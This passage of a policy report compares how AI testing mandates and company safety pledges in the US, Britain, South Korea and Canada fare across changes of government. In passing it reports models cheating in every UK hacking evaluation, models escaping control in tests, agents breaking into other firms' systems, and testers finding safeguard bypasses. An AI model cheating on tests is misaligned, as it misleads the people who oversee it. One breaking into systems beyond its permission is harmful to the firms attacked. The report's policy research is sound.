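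More state laws could make Congress either more or less likely to override them. Differing laws give companies a reason to seek a single national rule, and Representative Scott Peters, one of the FRONTIER Act's original supporters, argued for one as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But more state laws also mean more governors, attorneys general and legislators with a law to defend. New York weakened the patchwork argument by copying California's text, but that also made it easier for Congress to write one federal law that replaces both.

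So far, state laws have survived attempts to override them. Overrides have failed as a budget clause and in several draft bills, even though the president and most congressional leaders wanted one. The obstacles that would protect a federal testing statute also protect state laws, because an override normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Those obstacles have also kept Congress from passing its own testing requirement. However, less than eighteen months have passed since the Senate vote, and the surviving laws require little of developers. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it became law. A state law that blocked releases would give the industry much more reason to fight for an override.

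A federal override of state laws would not necessarily end mandatory evaluation. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked state laws without replacing them, but a federal law requiring outside tests could be stronger than any current state law. The effect of an override depends on whether federal duties begin before state duties end, and whether states may still set stricter rules.

### What the new majority could change

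Democrats take the majority in Congress in January 2027 after winning the midterm elections. Bills that have not passed by then, including the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, will lapse.

The new majority makes Congress less likely to override state laws without setting federal standards. In 2025 Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but they will no longer be able to pass one on their own. Preemption is now more likely to come through a bargain in which Democrats accept some limits on the states in return for federal testing requirements. Companies may favour such a deal. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed SB 53 in 2025, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*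 that two days after the midterms the group was calling for Congress to set such standards.

Democrats will find it harder to pass a testing law than to block a federal override of state laws, because passing one takes 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to defeat his veto. Maloy, a House Republican, supports the SAFE AI Act, but the bill needs far more Republican support. The White House can move faster without Congress. Its Super Intelligence Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

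Control of congressional committees will matter sooner than new laws. Chairs can hold hearings and demand documents, including the federal testing office's results and the unpublished framework for reviewing models under Executive Order 14409. That could improve publication, the weakest part of the federal arrangements, without a vote on any bill. Officials could still resist by citing classification or companies' trade secrets.

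Even if Congress moved quickly and enacted the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, the Act's 18-month delay would put most of its testing duties into effect on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before a new president takes office. That president would inherit a regulator with no record of enforcement and could easily slow its work.

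## Britain, South Korea and Canada compared

Between July 2024 and June 2025, Britain, South Korea and Canada all changed leaders when their AI testing policies were at different stages of becoming law. Britain had a testing office with no statutory basis, and the office kept growing. South Korea had passed a law that was not yet in force, and it took effect on time but without fines. Canada's bill had died before Parliament finished with it, and the government did not rush to replace it.

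### What three cases can show

A structured comparison uses the same questions for every case so that the answers can be compared. The questions here are the five points of durability. This method is good at exposing explanations that are too broad. For example, the British office outlasted the Conservative government without a statute, which is enough to refute the claim that a mandate always needs one to survive a change of government.

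Three cases cannot isolate a cause. Two possible explanations, whether the mandate was a statute and whether the main parties agreed on it, already allow four combinations, and three countries can fill at most three of them. Adding a third factor, such as whether a country has leading AI developers of its own, makes eight. The three governments were also reacting to the same events abroad, including Trump's turn against AI regulation in early 2025 and the rapid improvement of models, so they are not fully independent cases.

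### Britain: a testing office without a statute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK institute in November 2023, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had started that year with £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described its work to understand AI models as a first step that would later inform regulation. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 researchers. It had also tested publicly available models for hacking, chemical and biological knowledge, weak safeguards and autonomous action, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

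Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the office. On 14 February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit and gave it more work on crime. The American office lost "safety" from its name four months later, and its coverage narrowed in much the same way. The changes did not shrink the British institute, which had over a hundred technical experts by October 2026, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, so the institute had also survived a change of leader within Labour.

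The official count of the institute's tests is not very informative. In October 2025 the minister told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models since its founding (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Six months later the minister gave the same figure in another answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). Either testing had nearly stopped, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's other work, or officials were reusing an old number.

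The UK's AI Security Institute took two years to publish an overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduced that December. The report found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, which casts some doubt on the scores from such tests, including its own. It has also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

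The institute's funding has also grown. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is more than the taskforce's initial funding, and the institute's budget was already several times the size of the American office's.

### Access by goodwill

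The institute cannot make a company hand over a model. As with the American office, developers choose whether to share one before release and what to do about the findings. Sharing gives the government an early look at new models. It also gives the company free work from specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and cyberattacks that the company could not easily learn elsewhere. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests.

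A company can also ignore the institute's findings. The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch in June 2026. In a House of Lords exchange that month, published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member said that the testers had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The member asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. Anthropic may have fixed the worst problems before the release, but the voluntary system did not require it to.

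A more basic weakness appeared in September, when Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The reason, which emerged two weeks later, was that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

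British ministers lobbied against the policy and had won the access back by 12 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the first press reports of the request and the first reports of its reversal. But Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the gap was at least 32 days. Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

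A White House request with no legal force was enough to stop the testing. A British statute might well have prevented this, because Anthropic would have had a legal duty to Britain and only a request from the White House. But if the Commerce Department had sent another export-control letter like the one of June 2026, the company would have had contradictory legal duties to Britain and to the United States, where it is headquartered. Britain could then have kept the untested model off its own market, though British users would have gone without it. A domestic statute gives testing limited protection when the developers, and the government most able to pressure them, are abroad.

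### The binding rules that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Just before the election, the Commons science committee had worried that the institute might struggle to get models before release because it could not compel developers to provide them, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. In its reply to the committee, the new government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, said it would soon consult on it, and promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* said a bill on frontier models was already being drafted.

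No such law followed. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that nearly all AI should be regulated "at the point of use", by existing regulators in fields such as medicine and finance. That position is compatible with a special law for a few frontier models, but it shows that ministers' attention had shifted to the existing regulators. In August, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of control in tests, Narayan said the government would consider compulsory testing if it seemed useful, but warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism" (IT Pro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*).

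Britain's nearest thing to a testing law is a clause that ministers added to a cybersecurity bill on 19 October 2026. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company or a data centre relies on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and fall under the bill. Smith opposes the clause and so has a reason to read it broadly. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government presented the clause as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, and that secondary legislation will set the details after consultation. If the bill passes, most of the clause's force will therefore depend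 on the rules that later ministers write under it.

On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. These included the lack of statutory access to models, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a release. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also points out that the institute "is not a regulator". Twelve days later Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, created a cabinet committee on AI and offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He asked developers to be transparent but did not announce a law requiring this. Khan responded that "principles are not laws" in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared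 For AI* (2026).

### South Korea: a statute without fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The law passed despite the crisis because the ruling and opposition parties had already agreed on it, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026).

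Most of the Act promotes the AI industry, but one part imposes safety duties on operators of what it calls high-performance AI. The science ministry's enforcement decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ or more operations in training, the same level as California's law and ten times the EU's. These operators may have to adopt a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life, and report on how they carried them out (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026)). A developer can hardly assess a frontier model's risks without testing it, but because the duties are to plan and report, the amount of testing may depend largely on how thorough a plan the ministry will accept. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check their compliance before launch, so the law may influence what developers do both before and after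 release.

When Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025, he inherited an AI law that had not yet taken effect. Companies wanted its duties suspended, but the ministry refused after a public comment period from 12 November to 22 December. It finalised the decree largely as drafted and promised flexible enforcement, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, making South Korea the first country with legal safety requirements for frontier AI, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, although the EU's requirements had been in force since August 2025.

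The government suspended fines and fact-finding investigations under these duties for at least a year and opened a help desk for companies, according to Yoo (2026), *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes official documents in which the Ministry of Science and ICT said it wanted an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The article describes the grace period as lasting several years, but the ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* commits only to a minimum of one year. The ministry could therefore start fining companies in January 2027 or extend the suspension.

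Even then, officials will order a company to correct a problem before they penalise it, and the maximum fine will be 30 million won, or roughly $20,000 (Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*). California can fine a developer about fifty times as much for one violation. For a company that trains models above 10²⁶ operations, a corrective order and the resulting embarrassment would matter more than the money.

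Lee's government kept the Act's duties even though companies asked it not to. The fines were already low in the Act that the Assembly passed, and the government limited enforcement by using a ministry's discretion, which any statute leaves to some degree. The article for IAPP is right that the result resembles a moratorium on enforcement, but a company that ignores the Act is still breaking the law, and a later government could enforce it without going back to the Assembly.

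### Canada: a bill that never became law

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, but left the definition of that term to later regulations. The government wrote it before ChatGPT existed, and in November 2023 the minister responsible proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. The amendments would have created an early, binding evaluation mandate by requiring developers to assess foreseeable harms before making such a system available, and to test whether their measures against those harms worked.

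The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, more than two and a half years after its introduction, when Trudeau announced his resignation and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session and kills every unfinished government bill. The House of Commons can vote to revive a bill at the stage it had reached, but only within the same Parliament. Mark Carney became prime minister in March and called an election nine days later, so any revival would have had to start from the beginning.

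The Liberals, who had written the bill, won that election and could have reintroduced it. Instead, Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister, said that the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that the government would re-examine the old proposal. No replacement had reached Parliament by the end of 2025. The government had introduced a voluntary code in September 2023 as a stopgap until the Act took effect, and the code remained in place after the bill died. Its signatories agree to test advanced generative systems before deployment and to red-team them.

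Canada's AI safety institute also outlived the bill, because the government had created it by executive decision. It launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The British institute had announced a partnership with it that May, before it opened. The Canadian institute continued under Carney, and in July 2025 it joined the British one in funding research on AI alignment and took part in an international exercise in testing AI agents. But it mainly supports research. Its budget of about C$10 million a year is too small to test every new frontier model, and it has no power to demand access to one.

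### The three on the five points

| Point | Britain (December 2026) | South Korea (December 2026) | Canada (end of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None for developers | Binding safety duties since January 2026 | None; the bill had died |
| Testing activity | Government tests before and after release | Left largely to developers | Research and some joint tests |
| Coverage | Models that companies choose to share | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Companies that signed the voluntary code |
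| Publication of results | Regular reports, some on American models | Developers report to the ministry | Mostly research |
| Consequences for non-compliance | None | Corrective orders, with small fines suspended until at least January 2027 | None |

British officials can describe how the newest American models respond to attempted misuse, but they cannot require developers to share those models. South Korean officials can require developers to manage risks, but may learn about those risks mainly from the developers themselves. Which position is better depends on whether legal duties or actual tests matter more. Britain's is probably better for a government worried about what a model released next month can do, but clearly worse for one worried about what happens when a company stops cooperating.

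### Legal form or agreement between parties

Legal form explains the outcome in South Korea fairly well. Companies asked the government to suspend the safety duties. Officials refused but suspended the fines, which were at their discretion, so the statute protected the duties better than the penalties. Legal form also explains how Canada's bill could lapse in a day while the country's institute continued, since a bill has no legal force until Parliament passes it.

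Legal form explains the British case poorly. On Lewis's estimates, the lack of a statute should have roughly doubled the institute's risk of closure. Yet the institute survived changes of governing party and then of prime minister, and its technical staff roughly tripled. The lack of a statute arguably mattered in September 2026, when the institute lost access to new models. That loss bears on how well the arrangement works, but the threat came from Washington, and British politicians across the spectrum seem to have wanted the testing to continue.

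Agreement between parties more easily explains why Britain's institute survived. Labour had criticised the Conservatives for doing too little about frontier AI, so it had no reason to close the one body working on it. The institute would also be slow to rebuild, and de Figueiredo's model predicts that rivals will spare such programmes. South Korea also fits the explanation of agreement between parties, but its change of president was a much weaker test of the statute than it looks. Lee's Democratic Party already held a majority in the Assembly in December 2024, so the new president inherited a law that his own party had helped to pass.

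This second explanation fits Canada worst. Opposition members criticised the bill, and their objections helped to keep it in committee until time ran out. But the Liberals then won again and did not revive their own bill, and disagreement between parties cannot explain why one party changed its mind. The explanation also does not account for Britain, which still has no law despite agreement between parties. Labour had promised a law and had a large majority, and Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs sat on the committee that called for statutory powers.

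In both Britain and Canada, the party that had proposed binding rules held power but did not enact them, and the government kept a testing or research institute that placed little burden on developers. South Korea kept its rules but removed the penalties for breaking them. All three governments were courting AI investment in 2025, which may better explain what happened to penalties and legal duties than the form of the mandate or the parties' views of it. It is only a partial explanation, because South Korea wanted investment as much as the others and still brought its Act into force on schedule.

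None of the three countries is an example of the fourth combination, in which one party passes a testing statute over another's objections and the objecting party later takes power. A statute's protection would matter most in that situation. In all three countries, the incoming leader had either supported the policy or belonged to the party behind it, whereas Trump had campaigned on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order.

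## Company pledges and whether they were kept

No change of government since 2024 has cancelled a company pledge. Leading developers' pledges from the White House in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 remained in place when Trump returned to office, and six companies signed a new one with him in September 2026. The leading developers kept testing their models, but several published their results late, and three said they might lower their safeguards if rivals did not adopt comparable ones.

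### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight promises, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made that July. In the two about testing, the companies promised to have their own staff and independent experts red-team each major new model, covering weapons, hacking, self-replication and social harms such as bias. They also promised to publish a report on each model with the results, leaving out anything about dangerous abilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. They did not promise to hold back a model that did badly, or to let the government test it.

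The promises covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, they cover almost every flagship model released since. If it means the time of each model's release, they don't cover a new model that is slightly behind its best rival. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and the White House then changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

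The 2023 pledges do not depend on who governs. The companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text does not specify which jurisdiction's regulations count. A company could have argued that its pledge had expired after the EU's testing duty took effect in August 2025, or after California's SB 53 did in January 2026. The argument would have been stronger for the EU duty, since SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests.

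The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen organisations, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati ones, agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The strongest clause, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why, so a company can weaken its framework without breaking the pledge.

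A change of government could affect the Seoul pledge a little. Companies are to seek their home government's views on thresholds "as appropriate" and to share with it details that they cannot publish. A government with no interest in a particular danger could leave both provisions unused. Companies nevertheless continued to join. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that on 7 February 2025, 18 days after Trump took office, Britain's Labour government added signatories to the list that the Conservatives had started.

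### An audit of the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check on the White House promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They examined all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as in the original text, and searched for evidence up to 31 December 2024. A company earned a point only if its own published documents, not press reports or leaks, showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

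Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so many of these judgments were close. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, one promise is simply to protect children, and Meta got the point for working with child-safety organisations even though encryption on its platforms can hide abuse.

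The average score was 53%. The table gives the results for eight of the companies. A "no" means the researchers found no public evidence.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Red-teaming indicators met | Published safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | 1 of 3 | No |
| Amazon | 67% | 1 of 3 | Yes |
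| Meta | 67% | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | 2 of 3 | No |
| Apple | 13% | 0 of 3 | No |

The companies' overall scores make their record on testing look better than it was. The average for red-teaming was 35%, and six of the 16 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House list. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, largely because companies that made no audio or image models got those points automatically. The average for protecting model weights was 17% or 23%, depending on which of two inconsistent scores for the software company Palantir one uses.

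All 16 companies had published what their models could do, but only five had published safety evaluations. Companies would probably publish their models' abilities without a pledge, because doing so is good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through their agreements with the federal testing office.

The July 2023 signatories scored an average of 69% in the audit, compared with 45% for the companies that joined that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group already did. If so, some of the high scores reflect things companies would have done anyway. This cannot be checked because the audit has no scores from before the pledge. Its evidence also ends three weeks before Trump's inauguration, so it covers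 only how well companies kept their promises under the government that had asked for them.

### Newer audits and what documents leave out

Later audits look mostly at the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the frameworks' contents, including the conditions for halting deployment or development, how often the company tests, and who checks that it follows its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 audit that rated Anthropic highly for sharing test results, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

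Those scores are much lower than Wang and colleagues' because the standard is higher. A company can keep every promise it made in Seoul and still fall well short of the risk management expected of a nuclear operator. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025 comes closer to measuring what companies actually do. Of the seven companies it graded, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

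An audit of public documents can be too harsh. Apart from their promise on public reporting, the White House signatories never agreed to publish proof of what they did, and a company that describes its defences against theft in detail may help thieves. The audit can also be too lenient, because a company that hires one outside expert for an afternoon may earn the same point for external red-teaming as one that hires thirty for a month.

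Auditors can ask the companies directly. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon and other signatories in December 2024 asking for statements on their progress. MIT Technology Review had made a similar request that summer, and six of the first seven signatories replied. Asking can reveal work that a company never published, but the company still chooses what to disclose.

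Neither method is likely to reveal what happens when a test delays a product. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI ignored cybersecurity concerns its staff had raised months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' audit. The audit was right about what OpenAI had published, but documents of that kind would not have revealed the problem.

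### Late reports before and after January 2025

The promise to publish a report on each major model is easier to check because releases and reports both have dates. Some lapses are well known.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
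| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No separate report | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google defended itself by saying that the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians were not persuaded, and in August 2025 they accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no report because it was not a frontier model. That is a fair defence on one reading of the 2023 scope clause, which the White House drafted loosely.

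The longest of these delays came while Biden was president, so the change of government cannot have started the delays. Four of the five cases fall within the first seven months of 2025, but these are all cases that attracted criticism, and companies were also releasing models more often. A comparison would need the dates for every major release by the same companies in both periods.

### Frameworks that depend on rivals

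The first deadline for the Seoul frameworks fell in February 2025, three weeks into Trump's term. Meta published its first framework on 3 February and Google DeepMind revised its own the next day, though both could have missed the deadline without complaint from Washington. xAI published only a draft and promised a full version within three months, but took six. The final version set a specific but lenient limit, accepting a dishonesty rate of just under 50% on a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

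In its February revision, Google said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others "across the field adopt similar protocols". The company argued that its precautions would do society little good if other developers took none. OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

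Anthropic had already written in October 2024, before the election, that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, so the two clauses are not clearly a response to the new president. Competition had also increased. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price, on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. We therefore can't use the timing of later changes to separate the effect of a new rival from that of a new government.

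The frameworks also came to cover different risks. OpenAI's April version stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to its usage rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it presented as the product of its own research. But the EU's code of practice, published ten weeks earlier, also required signatories to assess that risk. Google and OpenAI had both signed the code, so it may have preserved some testing for manipulation that OpenAI's own framework no longer required.

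Anthropic made the biggest change. Since 2023, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this as a unilateral commitment. Anthropic would delay development only if it believed it was leading the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The new version also separated the steps Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it recommended for the whole industry.

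Anthropic justified dropping the promise partly on competitive grounds, arguing that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. It also blamed politics, writing that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and that safety had made little progress in Washington. This is the best evidence that a change of government can weaken a company's pledge, even though governments can't repeal it. Anthropic had expected regulation to bind its rivals eventually, and it gave up the promise when that looked unlikely.

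In the same revision, Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports, some with outside review, and a list of its safety goals. On the five points of durability, its framework therefore became weaker on consequences and stronger on publication. OpenAI's changes in November 2026 mostly tightened its requirements. It began to require safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

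### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House with senior leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The commitment covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to the summary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Each company is to set up "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems, and the staff who run the controls should have enough authority to do the job. An independent external auditor is to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee will read the reports from internal and external auditors. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time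 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also talked of a board of about ten people to oversee it.

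| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later more | 6 |
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outside experts | Risk assessment before deployment, plus red-teaming | Internal monitoring of abilities and behaviour |
| Outside check | Experts help to test models | Outside evaluations "as appropriate" | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
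| When to stop | No promise | If risks stay above the company's own threshold | No promise announced |
| Publication | A report on each major model | A safety framework and how the company applies it | No promise announced |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The new accord assigns responsibility within the company better than the 2023 text, which did not require anyone in particular to notice if a company skipped its red-teaming. Directors who receive an auditor's report cannot easily claim ignorance later, which could matter in court.

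The accord is weaker on testing itself. An auditor of controls checks whether a company follows its procedures, but the procedures may be poor. If a company's rules call for one hour of red-teaming, the auditor can confirm that the hour took place and pass the company. Press accounts differ on how far the audits go. Rugaber and colleagues describe an audit of the controls, while *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes an assessment of whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which would require some testing of models. The accord also leaves more to the companies than the 2023 list of dangers did, since hacking is the only danger the reported clauses single out.

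Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in July 2023, are missing from the 2026 list. Both compete at or near the frontier, and Microsoft had agreed only that May to let the federal testing office examine its models.

The two White House pledges came from presidents with opposite views on regulation. Biden's officials described the 2023 promises as a first step towards binding rules. Trump, who opposed federal legislation, offered his accord largely as a substitute for it, though Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called the accord "a start". Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to. Voluntary pledges suited both presidents, as well as companies that wanted to be seen acting without accepting a legal duty.

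### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have since given outside evaluators much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison is generous because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

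OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed subject and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

On 5 November, METR published its first major report from inside Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An audit of public documents could hardly have found this, since the August report was itself the public document. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because the evidence might help other developers speed up, so readers had to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

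Charnock and colleagues had called for this kind of access, and it has increased testing. It adds almost no legal force, because the companies choose the evaluators and can end the arrangement. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be tactful, though METR's criticism of the August report suggests that this incentive has not yet silenced it.

### Do companies keep testing because they want to?

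If pledges outlast governments because testing benefits the companies, testing should continue when nobody requires it. The closest example of such a period is 20 January to 2 August 2025, when no law in the United States or the EU required a developer to test a frontier model. Trump had revoked the American reporting duty, the EU's duties had not begun, and California had not yet passed SB 53.

The leading companies tested anyway and sometimes acted on the results to their own disadvantage. Anthropic added extra safeguards against biological misuse to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July. They were less reliable about publishing results, and four of the five lapses listed above happened in the same months. The companies apparently cared more about knowing what their models could do than about telling the public promptly.

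That supports the claim about self-interest, but developers faced more legal pressure during this period than it seems. They had known since 2024 when the EU's duties would start, and it makes little sense to dismantle a testing team in March if the law will require one in August. Google's new threshold for manipulation also fits the idea that European rules shape what companies test for.

Liability is another possible reason. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI faced a class action in California, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. A company that can show it tested carefully has a stronger defense in court. But it may hesitate to publish results that a plaintiff could quote, so fear of lawsuits could lead to more testing and less openness, much like the record of early 2025. Business customers might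 have a similar effect, since a bank that builds on a model will want to know how the model fails but can get the results privately.

By 2026 the government was applying pressure again. After Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, Fortune (2026) reported. The September accord followed a summer in which companies' agents broke into other firms' systems. The Straits Times cites a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Any of these pressures could explain the renewed promises, so self-interest is not needed as an explanation.

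The explanations make different predictions. If the law is the main reason, companies should test hardest where a legal duty applies, and do less for models that they use internally or do not sell in Europe. If customers are the main reason, developers that sell mainly to businesses should test more than those that earn most of their money from advertising. Meta's middling scores in Wang and colleagues' audit fit this explanation, and so do Google's high scores if one counts its cloud business, but two companies are too few to settle the question. If fear of incidents is the main reason, testing should rise after a serious break-in, both at the company responsible and at companies that were not involved, and the rise should fade if a year passes without another incident.

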